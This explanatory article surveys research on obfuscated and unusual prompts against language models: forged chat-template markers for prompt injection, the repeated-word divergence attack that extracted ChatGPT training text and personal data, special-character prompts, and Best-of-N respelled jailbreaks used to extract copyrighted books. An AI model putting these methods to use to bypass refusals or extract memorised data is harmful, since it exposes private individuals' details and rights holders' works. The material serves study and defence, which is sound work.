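# Can obfuscated prompts reach a language model's training data and servers?

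## How a prompt reaches the model, its training data and its servers

A large language model is a neural network that developers train on a vast amount of text to predict how a passage continues. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are online services that pass a person's prompt to such a model and send back the text it produces. Developers also train these models to refuse some requests. Security researchers use the term "jailbreak" for a prompt that gets the refused output anyway.

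Obfuscated prompts are known mostly for their use in jailbreaks. The writer of such a prompt respells it, encodes it, builds it from symbols, or adds imitations of the markers that a service uses internally, so that software or the model reads it differently from plain text. Their other effects are less clear. A prompt's route through a service limits what it can reach. Along that route are the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, which retain some of the text the model learned from; the operator's hidden instructions, which sit next to the user's message; and the machines that run the model, which handle other people's requests at the same time.

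### The path of one request

A request first meets a gateway, software that checks the account, counts usage and rejects oversized messages. The gateway does not interpret the message, so little about the text matters here except its length. Many services then apply an input filter, which may compute statistics on the characters or pass the message to a second model that judges its intent. The user's wording and spelling can affect that judgement. *SoK* (Hong, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 272 studies of prompt security, groups such filters with safety instructions and classifiers as guardrails, meaning anything that constrains the model's behaviour while it runs.

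The service then wraps the message in a chat template. A chat model only continues a sequence of tokens, which are units of text, often words or parts of words, each with its own number. Modular's *How does LLM inference work* shows GPT-5's tokeniser, the program that converts text into tokens, splitting "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog." into ten tokens, including 976 for "The" and 13 for the full stop. These numbers alone don't mark where a question ends and an answer begins, so the template adds special tokens, which developers reserve for control, to indicate the start and end of each message. According to Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, a model may continue the user's message instead of replying to it if the marker that opens the assistant's turn is missing.

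OpenAI documents one such template, called harmony, for its downloadable gpt-oss models. It has five roles, in descending order of authority: system, developer, user, assistant and tool. The system message contains the model's identity, its knowledge cutoff and the current date. The developer message contains what most services call the system prompt, the instructions a developer places before the user's message and normally hides from the user. The model receives these instructions in the same stream of tokens as the user's words, so a user's text can influence whether the model repeats them in its answer.

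Tokenisation determines whether a marker typed by a user reaches the model as a real marker or as ordinary text. Willison (2024), in *SQL injection-like attack on LLMs with special tokens*, gives an example from a small Microsoft model in which the same characters become one reserved number under the default setting and six ordinary numbers under a safer one. He credits the point to the researcher Andrej Karpathy, who compared the default to SQL injection, an attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command.

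*Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* (Edelman, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) describes the intended design, in which only the template can introduce special tokens and marker text inside a message stays ordinary. The software that model publishers ship often falls short of this. *Nameless Tokenization* (Yang, Jang and Lim, 2026) audited the tokenisers of 256 widely downloaded chat models by placing marker text in user messages. All 256 turned some of that text into reserved numbers with default settings, and 56.6 percent still did with the protective setting on. That setting covers only the tokens that a publisher has registered as special. In one Qwen model, it misses the markers around tool calls, tool results and the model's reasoning (*Same Bytes, Different Authority*, 2026). In the audit, the setting failed on 84.7 percent of the Qwen tokenisers and on none of the 16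 from Meta, Google and OpenAI. The audit covered only models that anyone can download. A hosted service may clean messages before they reach the tokeniser, so the audit gives no rate for commercial chatbots.

A forged marker can work without its reserved number. Yang and colleagues hid one instruction in data that they gave to five open models. The instruction succeeded in 62.4 percent of trials without any marker, 99.9 percent when forged markers became real special tokens, 92.8 percent when the same markers stayed plain text, and 93.0 percent when the markers were misspelled. Most of the gain therefore came from text that only looks like the start of a new turn. The reserved number mattered much more once the prompt had some protection. When the researchers added a sentence telling the model to treat the user's message as data, the unmarked instruction's success rate on Llama-3.1-8B fell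 to 4.1 percent. The forged turn still succeeded in 98.3 percent of trials with its reserved numbers and in 50.0 percent without them.

Edelman and colleagues found a similar weakness in frontier models. They planted fake markers and a request written in a user's style inside tool output, such as an email the model had fetched. The models carried out the planted task more than 95 percent of the time, except Gemini 3.1 Pro, which did so 72.5 percent of the time.

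The tokens now go to the core of the inference server, the software that runs the model. Ubicloud, a cloud company, describes the widely used open-source server vLLM as having a front end that converts text to tokens and back, and a core that schedules requests and executes the model. While the model processes a prompt, the server caches intermediate results for each token to avoid recomputing them. It can also reuse these results across requests. Red Hat's *Serve LLMs efficiently with vLLM* gives the example of requests that share a system prompt. A prompt's content and length therefore affect how much memory it uses, how long it takes to process and whether it matches something already in the cache.

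Requests don't need to contain strange text to cause failures in a server. *Continuous Discovery of Vulnerabilities in LLM Serving Systems with Fuzzing* (2026) describes an automated tool that sends many requests at once to vLLM and SGLang, another open-source server. The tool found failures to keep cached data separate, requests that degraded one another's performance, and losses of availability, even though every request was valid and used documented features.

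The model assigns a probability to every possible next token, given all the tokens so far. The server picks a token, appends it and repeats the process until it reaches a stopping point. At this stage, every token in the prompt can influence the output, but only the output. The model cannot open a file, read a clock or look up the type of chip it runs on.

Tools change that. In harmony, the model ends a tool request with a special token, and the server stops there. Outside software runs the tool and adds the result to the conversation as a new message, and the model continues. The operator chooses the tools. vLLM's operators, for instance, name the tool servers at launch, and vLLM's *GPT OSS* explains that the software then writes the tools into the system prompt. One common tool is a sandbox, an isolated environment in which a chatbot runs code. A prompt can lead the model to write a program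 that inspects the sandbox. The program's output is a real observation of the sandbox, which need not be the machine that runs the model.

Finally, an output filter may check the answer before the user receives it. The user cannot interact with this filter directly but can influence what it checks, for example by asking for the answer in an unusual form.

### What training leaves in the weights

Memorisation is the storing of particular training text in a model's weights so that the model can reproduce it, and training data extraction is the recovery of that text by querying the model. Both follow from the way developers train. For a training text with tokens x₁, x₂, … xₙ, training lowers the loss

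L(θ) = −Σ log f_θ(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁),

where f_θ is the probability that a model with weights θ gives to each token after the ones before it. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2020), in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, point out that the best possible solution to this task is to memorise what follows every opening in the training set.

A language model is far too small to store all its training text word for word. OpenAI trained GPT-2 on 40 gigabytes of web text, but the largest version has 1.5 billion weights, which take up about 3 gigabytes at two bytes each, roughly a thirteenth of the text. GPT-2 still memorised some passages, even though on average it predicted its training text only slightly better than unseen text, which many people had taken as a sign that such models do not memorise. Carlini and colleagues generated many samples from GPT-2 and picked out 1,800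 to which it gave a suspiciously high probability, for example by comparison with another model. With OpenAI's help, they confirmed that more than 600 of these were word-for-word training text. They included names, phone numbers and code, and some of the text came from a single document. Larger versions of GPT-2 leaked more training text than smaller ones.

The prompts in that study were short, ordinary openings with no obfuscation. Carlini and colleagues note that a model can also emit memorised text when users aren't trying to extract it.

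A model stores memorised passages in its weights, which provide no access to the original files. To run the model, a service loads the weights into memory. The training files stay wherever the developer keeps them and are not read during text generation, so a prompt cannot search the training set or retrieve the next page of a document from it. At most, a prompt can make the model likely to generate a passage it has already memorised.

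### Four kinds of obfuscation

The alterations that make a prompt obfuscated fall into four kinds:

- Respelling changes the characters and leaves the words recoverable, for example through swapped letters, look-alike letters from another alphabet or invisible characters inside a word.
- Encoding puts the whole text into another representation, such as a cipher, which the model has to convert back.
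- Unusual symbols or repetition produce text unlike ordinary writing, such as one word over and over. Prompts of this kind have made chatbots emit training text.
- Imitated control markers copy the special tokens of a chat template or of an image slot. In at least one case such text crashed an inference server.

Respelling and encoding are useful for jailbreaks because, according to Hong and colleagues' taxonomy, a model can work out meanings that a filter misses when it checks only the surface of the text. Repetition and imitated markers act on the model's prediction of the next token, or on the software around the model, and don't depend on hiding a meaning.

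Writers can combine these kinds of obfuscation. Yang and colleagues generated 16,415 altered spellings of control markers using changes of case, invisible characters and full-width letters, and 27.3 percent still put a reserved number into the token stream. Filters that search messages for a list of marker strings blocked all of these, but they also damage harmless messages that quote a marker.

### What an attacker might reach, and what would prove it

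An attacker uses a jailbreak to get content that the developer has trained the model to refuse to provide, which need not be secret. An attacker who targets training data wants text that the model memorised, perhaps a private address or a chapter of a book. Application secrets are the system prompt and whatever else the operator has put into the conversation, such as tool descriptions or customer records. They belong to one application and may have no connection with training. An attacker who targets the serving system wants to slow or crash the server, or to learn about its internals, including its software, the files in its sandbox and other users' prompts.

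Chatbots answer questions about the model, its training data and its servers, but their answers prove very little. A model with no tool for examining its hardware can still describe its processors fluently, because its training text contains many such descriptions. Even a correct answer may only repeat text from the prompt. In harmony, the prompt format for gpt-oss models, the system message includes the model's name and knowledge cutoff, so a model that states its cutoff may just be repeating that message. The format does not check the date against the training data.

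A leak therefore counts only if the output matches an independent source or has a measurable effect outside the conversation. For training data, the output must match the training set itself or a text that existed before the model, and the match must be long or odd enough to rule out a good guess. Carlini and colleagues give the example of GPT-2 completing a San Francisco address with the correct zip code, which is memorisation only in a loose sense, like knowing how to spell a word. They also recovered 128-bit identifiers, which a model could not produce by luck. The text also must not come from the prompt. A model reveals nothing when it repeats a supplied sentence or puts it into lower case, and the same must hold when it decodes a passage the user encoded.

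Confirming a supposed system prompt requires matching it to the operator's actual text. Getting the same words from several fresh conversations is weaker support, since a model can generate the same false text repeatedly. Claims about the serving system require a reproducible crash, an entry in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities (a CVE), or a measurement. *From Models to Services* (2026) reports a good example of measurement, an audit of 17 commercial providers by Gu and colleagues in the second half of 2024. Using response times rather than the models' output, they detected prompt caching at eight providers, seven of which shared the cache between users.

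Determining whether obfuscation is responsible for a prompt's success requires testing the same request in plain text. Yang and colleagues did this in their audit of tokenisers, and the plain instruction succeeded more than six times in ten without any obfuscation.

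## Repeated words and special characters that made chatbots emit training text

In 2020, Carlini and colleagues searched Google by hand for GPT-2 outputs that looked memorized. The passages they confirmed came to about 0.00001 percent of the model's training data. Either the model leaked very little, or the manual search missed most of what it leaked.

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, found that the second explanation was mostly right. Like the GPT-2 study, they used plain prompts, in this case five-token snippets of Wikipedia, but they automated the check for memorised text. They found more than 165,000 distinct memorised sequences in a billion tokens of GPT-2's output. All 18 models in this part of the study emitted memorised text without any obfuscation, and the larger models in a family usually emitted more.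 An odd prompt was useful only with ChatGPT, from which plain prompts recovered almost nothing.

### Why chat training hid memorised text

Nasr and colleagues use two definitions of memorisation. A training text is extractably memorised if someone without access to the training set can construct a prompt that makes the model produce the text exactly. It is discoverably memorised if the model produces it when prompted with the passage that precedes it in the training set. The second test requires the training data, so outsiders can rarely run it, but it gives a rough idea of how much memorised text there is to find. Prompting GPT-Neo 6B, an open model, with plain snippets of text recovered about 35 percent of the discoverably memorised passages in a published sample.

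The chat model gpt-3.5-turbo, which Nasr and colleagues used as their version of ChatGPT, looked much safer than gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, a related model that continues text instead of holding a conversation. In 50 million tokens of gpt-3.5-turbo's output, only 0.02 percent belonged to a copied sequence of 50 tokens, compared with at least 0.85 percent for gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct.

The researchers attribute the difference to alignment, the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. A base model, which has not had this training, continues whatever text it receives, so an attacker can enter half a sentence from the web and see whether the model produces the rest. This doesn't work through a chat template, because the model answers the half sentence instead of finishing it. Alignment also trains the model to evade such requests. When the researchers asked ChatGPT to continue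 a passage about the BBC's staff numbers, it replied that the passage was incomplete and mentioned its last knowledge update, although it had memorised the passage.

### Divergence through endless repetition

Nasr and colleagues got past both obstacles by asking ChatGPT to repeat a single word forever. The model repeated the word several hundred times and then began producing unrelated text, a behaviour they call divergence. Much of that text was nonsense, but a small fraction was copied word for word from training data. The attack made ChatGPT emit memorised text about 150 times as often as ordinary prompts did.

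The request to repeat a word is in readable English and isn't obfuscated. After a few hundred repetitions, though, the model has to continue text that resembles hardly any ordinary document.

The model leaked training text only when the repeated word was a single token. With words of several tokens, it either kept repeating them or declined the task. The researchers measured this more precisely on the related instruct model, which reveals its probabilities. After a few hundred copies of a one-token word, the chance of another copy fell from 90 percent to below 0.1 percent. For words of two or three tokens, it stayed above 99 percent even after several thousand copies. Some one-token words produced memorised text more than 164 times as often as others.

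The researchers spent $200 on queries and recovered more than 10,000 unique passages. Several hundred were longer than 1,000 characters, and the longest, a website's terms of service, had more than 4,000. The passages included paragraphs from novels, complete poems such as "The Raven", the abstract of a *Nature* paper, fragments of JavaScript and explicit material from dating sites.

More than 93 percent of the strings appeared only once, which suggests that many more remained. Good-Turing estimation, which uses the share of finds seen exactly once as the chance that the next find will be new, gives a lower bound of 1.5 million memorised 50-token sequences for ChatGPT. Nasr and colleagues think this is far too low. They estimate that if ChatGPT followed the same curve as GPT-Neo 6B, the total would be closer to hundreds of millions of sequences, or about a gigabyte of text. That larger figure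 extrapolates from a small sample of one model to the behaviour of another, so it deserves much less confidence than the 10,000 passages they actually recovered.

### How the researchers verified the text

OpenAI has not published ChatGPT's training data, so the researchers substituted nine terabytes of text from four public training collections: The Pile, RefinedWeb, RedPajama and Dolma. They built a suffix array, a sorted index of every position in the text, which lets a program find any string by binary search.

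An output counted as memorised if at least 50 tokens in a row appeared in this collection. To choose the threshold, the researchers looked for overlaps between the collection and news articles written later. Leaving out direct quotations, they found no overlap longer than 25 tokens, and they doubled that number to be safe. They also discarded strings with little variety, such as lists of numbers, because these could match by accident.

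A match shows that the text was on the web, which doesn't strictly prove that OpenAI trained on it. But the prompt contained only a short instruction and one word, so a matching 50-token passage almost certainly came from the model's training. Some of the output also contained randomly generated strings, including a bitcoin address and parts of web addresses, that no model could produce by chance.

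The larger error is an undercount. The researchers searched Google by hand for 494 outputs and found 150 of them on the web, nearly word for word. The automatic check against the nine-terabyte collection had matched only 70, so its count is probably too low by about half.

The researchers also used the extracted text to test the effect of alignment. They took the 1,000 longest passages, gave each model all but the last 50 tokens of each, and asked it to finish. ChatGPT completed 3.5 percent of the passages and the related instruct model completed 75 percent. Both models evidently store the same passages, and alignment mostly stopped ChatGPT from reciting them but did not remove them. This is the strongest evidence in the study that the repetition prompt made a difference, because ChatGPT had already emitted every one of those passages under repetition but failed to complete more than 90 percent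 of them when simply asked to continue the text.

A real attacker would need to recognise memorised text without a nine-terabyte collection to check against. Nasr and colleagues tried a score from the GPT-2 study. It divides the model's perplexity on a passage (how badly it predicts the text) by the passage's size after file compression. A low score indicates text that the model predicts well even though it is not simply repetitive. They found that the score separated memorised passages from invented ones with high precision.

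### Personal data and OpenAI's response

The output contained personal details of dozens of people, including an email signature with its owner's contact information. To measure how often this happened, the researchers searched 15,000 outputs for phone and fax numbers, email and postal addresses, social media handles, names and birthdays, and looked up each candidate in their collection. They found memorised personal data in 16.9 percent of the outputs they tested. Of the outputs that seemed to contain personal data, 85.8 percent contained real personal data.

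Asking a model directly for personal data seems to work much less well. In the experiments in *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?* (2026), models given no clue about a particular person wrote many email addresses and phone numbers, but very few were real. The comparison is loose because the models were different, but the difference in results makes sense. A model that has to compose an address will usually invent one, whereas ChatGPT after divergence was reciting documents that happened to contain addresses, and the attacker had no control over whose details came up.

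Nasr and colleagues discovered the flaw on July 11, 2023, reported it to OpenAI on August 30 and waited 90 days before publishing. They worked with OpenAI on a mitigation. Other people had independently noticed the strange behaviour by early August, but did not realise that the model was reproducing its training data. *Special Characters Attack* (Bai and colleagues, 2024) reports that commercial services had fixed the repeated-word vulnerability by May 2024. Blocking a prompt does not remove the memorised text from the model's weights, so other prompts may still extract it.

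### Attention sinks as an explanation

Nasr and colleagues guessed that endless repetition causes divergence because it might act like the special token that developers put between documents when they join them into training text. The model learns to ignore whatever came before that token, and OpenAI prevents users from inserting it. In LLaMA 7B, an open model from Meta, the researchers saw part of the model's internal state for the repeated word move rapidly toward its state for the token that opens a text. LLaMA also diverged, but it did not emit training data.

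Yona, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models*, worked out the mechanism in more detail. It lies in attention, the operation by which a model combines information from different tokens. For token i, an attention head computes a weighted average over the tokens so far:

outputᵢ = Σⱼ aᵢⱼ vⱼ, with aᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ) / Σₗ exp(sᵢₗ),

where vⱼ is the content that token j contributes and the score sᵢⱼ sets how strongly token i draws on it. The weights must add up to one, even when no earlier token is useful. Models therefore learn to put spare attention on the first token, which researchers call an attention sink. Sinks help a model to write fluently.

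To use a sink, the model must identify the first token. In LLaMA-2, heads in the first attention layer tend to attend to tokens other than the current one. The first token has nothing before it, so it can only attend to itself, which gives it a distinctive internal state. One or two neurons in an early layer respond to this state by adding very large values to it, and those values cause later layers to attend to the first token.

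A long run of one word defeats this test. Suppose k ordinary tokens come before n copies of the word, and every score lies between m and M. The ordinary tokens together then receive at most

k·e^M / (k·e^M + n·e^m)

of the attention, and this fraction shrinks toward zero as n grows. The copies get the rest. In the first layer they all contribute the same content, because the model uses position to compute the scores and not the content. Their average is therefore the same as the contribution of one copy, and that is also what the layer would compute if the word stood alone at the start of a text. Yona and colleagues prove a more general version, in which the state of the last copy converges to that of the lone word through the entire network. The model marks the copies as first tokens, gives them far too much attention, and stops following the instruction. The argument may also explain why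 words of several tokens were harmless, since a mixture of different tokens does not average out to any single one.

The researchers tested this circuit in LLaMA-1 7B, LLaMA-2 7B, Llama 3 8B Instruct and Mistral 7B Instruct. In all four, repetition increased the size of the internal states toward that of the first token, and switching off the responsible neurons reduced it. Llama 3 needed about nine times as many repetitions as LLaMA-1. The researchers also wrote a patch that holds the neuron at its normal value for every token after the first. With the patch, a LLaMA model resumed repeating the word, and scores on five standard benchmarks changed by less than two points in the three models they checked.

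This is good evidence about divergence in those four models, but it does not explain the leak. Yona and colleagues acknowledge that it remains unclear how attention sinks lead to training data. Some words never produce a sink in LLaMA-2, the only model whose first layer behaved as described. Their evidence of leakage is also thin. The example they discuss comes from Pythia-12b, a research model with public training data, which diverged into a passage about 3D printing. They traced the passage to a web page in the training set, but it only paraphrases that page. It would fail the 50-token test, and a model could write it from general knowledge. They also could not examine ChatGPT, because OpenAI keeps its weights private.

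A filter that detects one word repeated many times would catch the prompt that Nasr and colleagues used, but it could miss other prompts that act on the same circuit. Yona and colleagues found that different words can activate the same neurons if one attention head handles them all, so a prompt could produce attention sinks without repeating a word. They did not measure how often such prompts leak training data.

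### Special characters

Bai and colleagues tested whether prompts made of special characters, alone or mixed with English letters, could make a model emit memorised text. Web pages, code and emails are full of structural symbols, such as the braces in data files and the @ and # signs in messages and posts. A model trained on such material may have memorised which texts occur with which symbols. Bai and colleagues tried these prompts on open models and commercial chatbots and obtained code, web pages and personal information, as well as some outputs that ran on without stopping. They conclude that special characters trigger memorised text more strongly than repeated words do.

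Their evidence is weaker than that of Nasr and colleagues. One of their two measures, which they call semantic output, counts outputs that contain meaningful text without checking whether the text existed before, so it tells us little about memorisation. Braces usually appear with code, so a model that has learned what code looks like will probably respond to them with code, and the measure counts a newly written function as well as a copied one.

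The other measure counts only leaks that the researchers confirmed by hand, and its figures are far lower. These cases are evidence that symbol prompts can sometimes bring out training text, but they do not establish that symbols work better than repetition. Commercial services had already fixed the repeated-word attack, so a symbol prompt could outperform it there even if symbols aren't the stronger trigger. A fair comparison would run both kinds of prompt on the same unprotected model and check all the output with the same test for word-for-word copying.

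### An attack that retrains the model

Chat training can also be undone without any strange text. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from Aligned, Production Language Models* (Nasr, Rando and colleagues, 2025) describes two attacks that recovered thousands of training examples from commercial models. This paper is the version of the ChatGPT study that appeared at the machine learning conference ICLR. The survey *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) identifies the two attacks as divergence and fine-tuning.

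Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples. Some companies sell this as a service: customers upload examples and get a private version of the model. The attacker uses fine-tuning to push the model back toward continuing text, as it did originally. *Retracing the Past* (Ko, Billa and colleagues, 2025) reproduced a version in which the examples come from The Pile and the later prompts are ordinary snippets of Wikipedia. This is not a prompt attack, because it changes the model's weights and requires access that ordinary chatbot users lack. A filter that inspects prompts for odd text would not detect it. The attack does support the view that alignment hides memorised text without deleting it.

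### Tests on other and newer models

Ko and colleagues provide the most useful independent comparison. They ran several attacks on three base models and three chat models, collected 500 outputs for each attack, and searched public training collections for exact matches of 50 tokens. The table shows the percentage of outputs with such a match. A dash means they give no result for that combination.

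| Method | LLaMA 1 65B (base) | Llama 2 70B (base) | OLMo 7B (base) | Llama 2 70B (chat) | Llama 3 70B (chat) | Llama 3.1 8B (chat) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated word | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Repeated end-of-text token | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Wikipedia snippets | 7.0 | 8.6 | 1.4 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| Random tokens | 7.4 | 10.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0.0 |
| Optimised strings | 16.0 | 22.2 | 6.0 | 1.2 | – | – |
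| Fine-tuning, then Wikipedia snippets | – | – | – | 1.4 | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| Mismatched fine-tuning, then optimised strings | – | – | – | 3.0 | 6.0 | 2.8 |

Repeated-word prompts produced one passage of training text in 3,000 attempts. When Ko and colleagues gave Llama 2 70B 500 repetition prompts, it diverged from the repetition in 78 percent of cases, but usually into meaningless text. Getting a model to stop repeating a word is evidently a separate problem from getting it to recite training text, and ChatGPT in 2023 was unusual in reciting so readily. Nasr and colleagues had already reported that their prompt worked on no other commercial model they tried. They speculate that OpenAI trained gpt-3.5-turbo on the same data many times over, which makes models memorise more.

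These results have wide margins of error. Zero successes in 500 attempts is compatible with a true rate of about 0.6 percent, and an attacker with a modest budget can send many thousands of prompts. The percentages are also based on whole outputs, so they are not directly comparable to the share of tokens that Nasr and colleagues measured.

On base models, plain Wikipedia snippets worked far better than repetition and about as well as random tokens, so meaningless text gave little or no advantage without chat training. On two of the three chat models, random tokens succeeded six times in 500, while the snippets succeeded once or not at all. This is the closest thing to an independent test of the special-character idea, but most random tokens are not structural symbols, and the counts are too small to support a firm conclusion.

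The optimised strings came out of an observation about divergence. Ko and colleagues tracked the model's uncertainty about the next token, which they measured as entropy:

H = −Σ p log p,

where the sum runs over every possible next token and p is its probability. H is low when the model is sure what comes next and high when many tokens seem about equally likely. Just before Llama 2 recited a memorised text, in one case the psalm "The Lord is my shepherd", entropy rose sharply and stayed high for several tokens. Nonsense and simple repetition usually lacked this sustained rise. The researchers then searched for strings of tokens that keep entropy as high as possible, and these at least doubled the yield on base models. They do not claim that high entropy is enough to cause a leak, only that leaks did not seem to occur without it.

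This is the clearest case of strange text outperforming plain text at extraction, but the conditions favored the attacker. The search needs access to the model's weights. For the chat models, the researchers left out the chat template, which a hosted service normally adds to every message. On the one chat model for which they give a figure, the strings alone did no better than random tokens. They got the higher rates in the last row of the table by first fine-tuning the model on questions paired with the wrong answers. Ko and colleagues leave tests on services such as ChatGPT to future work.

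Google tested repetition on its own models and could compare the output with their real training data. *Gemini 2.5* (2025), the technical report on that model family, says that Gemini 2.0 Flash and Flash-Lite diverged about 69 percent of the time and the Gemini 2.5 models about 59 percent. Roughly 0.2 percent of the output after divergence counted as memorised. If that rate refers to whole outputs, about one prompt in 850 succeeded against Gemini 2.5. In its tests of memorisation, Google observed no personal information in the memorised output of either generation. These are a company's figures about its own products, but they agree with Ko and colleagues' finding that models still diverge when they repeat a word and rarely recite training text when they do.

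There appear to be no published tests of either prompt method on models released in 2026, or of the special-character method on models released in 2025.

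## Books extracted from commercial models, with and without respelled instructions

The repeated-word attack on ChatGPT did not let the attacker choose which document to extract. An attacker who wants a particular text, such as a novel, can instead give the model its opening words and ask for the rest. Chat training should prevent this, and in the ChatGPT of 2023 it mostly did. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues tried the method on four later commercial models in *Extracting Books from Production Language Models* (2026). Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 continued a book only after the researchers sent many randomly respelled versions of the instruction, while Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 did so without any respelling.

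### Whole books in open-weight models

The idea that a model might have memorised an entire novel came from work on open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. In *How much do open-weight LLMs memorize specific books?*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues measured how much of 200 books a range of these models had memorised. The books came from Books3, a collection developers have often used for training. Earlier studies had mostly sampled training data at random, which gives an average memorisation rate but shows little about any one book.

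How much of a book a model had memorised varied greatly with the model family, the size of the model and the book. At the extreme, Cooper and colleagues generated all of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* almost word for word from Llama 3.1 70B, an open-weight model from Meta.

They used no obfuscation, but they had two advantages that customers of a commercial service lack. They worked with base models, which had no chat training to get past, and they could read the probability of every possible next token and search for the most likely continuation. A chat service usually returns only finished text.

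### A short probe, then requests to continue

Between mid-August and mid-September 2025, Ahmed and colleagues tried to extract thirteen books, eleven under copyright in the United States and two (*Frankenstein* and *The Great Gatsby*) in the public domain. They mostly picked books that Llama 3.1 70B had memorised heavily, which made success more likely.

Each attempt began with a probe, in which the researchers sent the model a short passage from the start of a book, asked it to continue, and compared the reply with the real next passage. They went on only if the reply scored at least 0.6 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. For Claude and GPT-4.1, they used a known jailbreak method called Best-of-N, which sends random variations of one prompt until one works. They set a limit of 10,000 variations per book.

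After a successful probe, the researchers repeatedly asked the model to continue until it refused, it wrote a phrase such as "THE END", the service returned an error, or they reached a request limit. The opening passage was the only part of the book they supplied in these runs, so any long match after it had to come from the model.

None of the four companies has published its training data, so the researchers needed another way to rule out lucky guesses. They ran the same probe on *The Society of Unknowable Objects*, a novel published on July 31, 2025, months after the latest of the four models' training cutoffs, in January 2025. The probe failed on every model, as expected if the method recovers memorised text rather than prompting good imitations.

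Extraction also failed on all four models for one of the thirteen target books, *The Duchess War*, which came out in 2012 and is in Books3. A book can therefore predate the models and be in a common training collection without being extractable by this method.

### How near-verbatim recall works

The exact 50-token match that Nasr and colleagues required suits short passages, but a model that recites a chapter may drop a word or change some punctuation and then carry on correctly. Ahmed and colleagues therefore measured near-verbatim recall, the share of a book that appears in the output in long, nearly exact blocks:

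nv-recall = m / |B|,

where m is the number of matched words in those blocks and |B| is the number of words in the book.

To find m, a program first lists the runs of identical words that occur in the same order in the book and the output. It joins runs separated by at most two words and discards any result shorter than 20 words. It then joins the remaining blocks across gaps of up to ten words and keeps only those with at least 100 matched words. The words in the gaps never count as matches. In one 150-word passage that Claude produced from *Frankenstein*, six runs merged into a block of 141 matched words.

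The measure ignores passages that appear out of order, counts a repeated passage only once, and does not count paraphrase. GPT-4.1's continuation of *A Game of Thrones* had the right characters and roughly the right events, but almost none of its wording matched the novel.

### The first Harry Potter book

All four models produced text from *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*. The table counts attempts up to the respelled instruction that produced the best-scoring reply. The cost covers only the requests to continue, since the probes were cheap.

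| Model | Respelled attempts | Requests to continue | Cost | Longest block, in words | Near-verbatim recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 258 | 480 | $119.97 | 6,658 | 95.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 5,179 | 31 | $1.37 | 821 | 4.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | none | 171 | $2.44 | 9,070 | 76.8% |
| Grok 3 | none | 52 | $8.16 | 6,337 | 70.3% |

The word counts in the paper's appendix give slightly lower percentages. The book has 82,382 words, and Claude's output has 76,001 matched words, or 92.3 percent of the book. The same calculation gives 3.9 percent for GPT-4.1, 74.0 percent for Gemini and 69.0 percent for Grok. The reductions are too small to affect the conclusions.

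GPT-4.1's 4.0 percent is still about 3,200 words of the novel, all from the first chapter, because the model refused to continue past it. To test whether it had memorised more, the researchers started again from the first sentence of every chapter and retried after refusals. They recovered more text across the books they tested, although this method also supplied more of each book in the prompts. The low figure in the table therefore partly reflects GPT-4.1's refusals and is a poor guide to how much of the book its weights contain.

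Claude cost more mostly because each request included the text produced so far, so the run used about 29 million input tokens to produce 118,000 output tokens. Cost does not seem to be a serious obstacle for someone who wants to prove that a model memorised a book, but it makes extraction a poor way to obtain one. Ahmed and colleagues acknowledge that there are easier ways to pirate books.

### What respelling contributed

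Respelling helped only with the opening request, which Claude and GPT-4.1 would otherwise have refused. The later requests asked for more text without respelling. The text itself came from memorisation. Gemini and Grok reproduced most of the same novel without any respelled instructions, and thousands of respelled instructions failed to extract the novel published after the training cutoffs.

The altered instruction worked as an ordinary jailbreak, whereas the strange input in the repeated-word attack seemed to disrupt the model's prediction of the next token. Because the refused content was training text, the jailbreak was also the first step of an extraction.

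The number of attempts is a poor predictor of how much text a model will produce. For the Harry Potter book, GPT-4.1 needed about twenty times as many attempts as Claude and produced far less of it. For *A Game of Thrones*, the best replies came after 7,842 attempts on GPT-4.1 and six on Claude, but Claude produced only 5.6 percent of the book. For *The Great Gatsby*, the two models needed five and six attempts.

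The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the altered spelling from the effect of trying many times. Plain requests to Claude failed in the initial experiments, which is why the researchers turned to Best-of-N. But their pool of variations included the unaltered instruction, and GPT-4.1 sometimes refused a request and later accepted an identical one. Suppose a plain instruction succeeded only once in a thousand independent attempts. The chance of at least one success in 5,179 attempts would then be

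1 − 0.999⁵¹⁷⁹ ≈ 99.4 percent.

Real attempts may not be independent, and nobody knows the true success rate of the plain instruction. A fair test would send the plain instruction to Claude and GPT-4.1 as many times as the respelled versions. Without that test, the evidence supports the claim that many varied attempts overcome refusals, but it doesn't establish how much the respelling contributes.

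The results for Gemini and Grok also do not show that those services were unprotected. Gemini sometimes returned an empty reply with a link to Google's explanation of its safeguards against reciting copyrighted material. The researchers adjusted how they ran requests on each service, partly to avoid output filters. Gemini needed no respelled instructions, but the researchers still had to make some effort to get around a safeguard to reach its high recall.

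### How far the results generalise

The Harry Potter figures are among the highest in the study. Of the 45 runs that got past the probe, 34 recovered 10 percent of the book or less, according to the word counts in the appendix. Eight of the eleven higher results came from Claude, which reproduced more than 94 percent of *1984*, *Frankenstein* and *The Great Gatsby*. Grok exceeded 10 percent on two books, Gemini on one and GPT-4.1 on none.

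One model's results could also differ sharply between similar books. Gemini produced about three quarters of the first Harry Potter novel but nothing from the fourth that met the threshold. Claude produced 97.5 percent of *The Great Gatsby* and 0.1 percent of *Catch-22*. All of these books are famous, so popularity alone cannot explain the differences. The researchers had also tuned Gemini's settings on the first Harry Potter novel before using them on the others, which probably raised its score on that book. When they tried nine settings on every book, they extracted more text from some books with a different setting.

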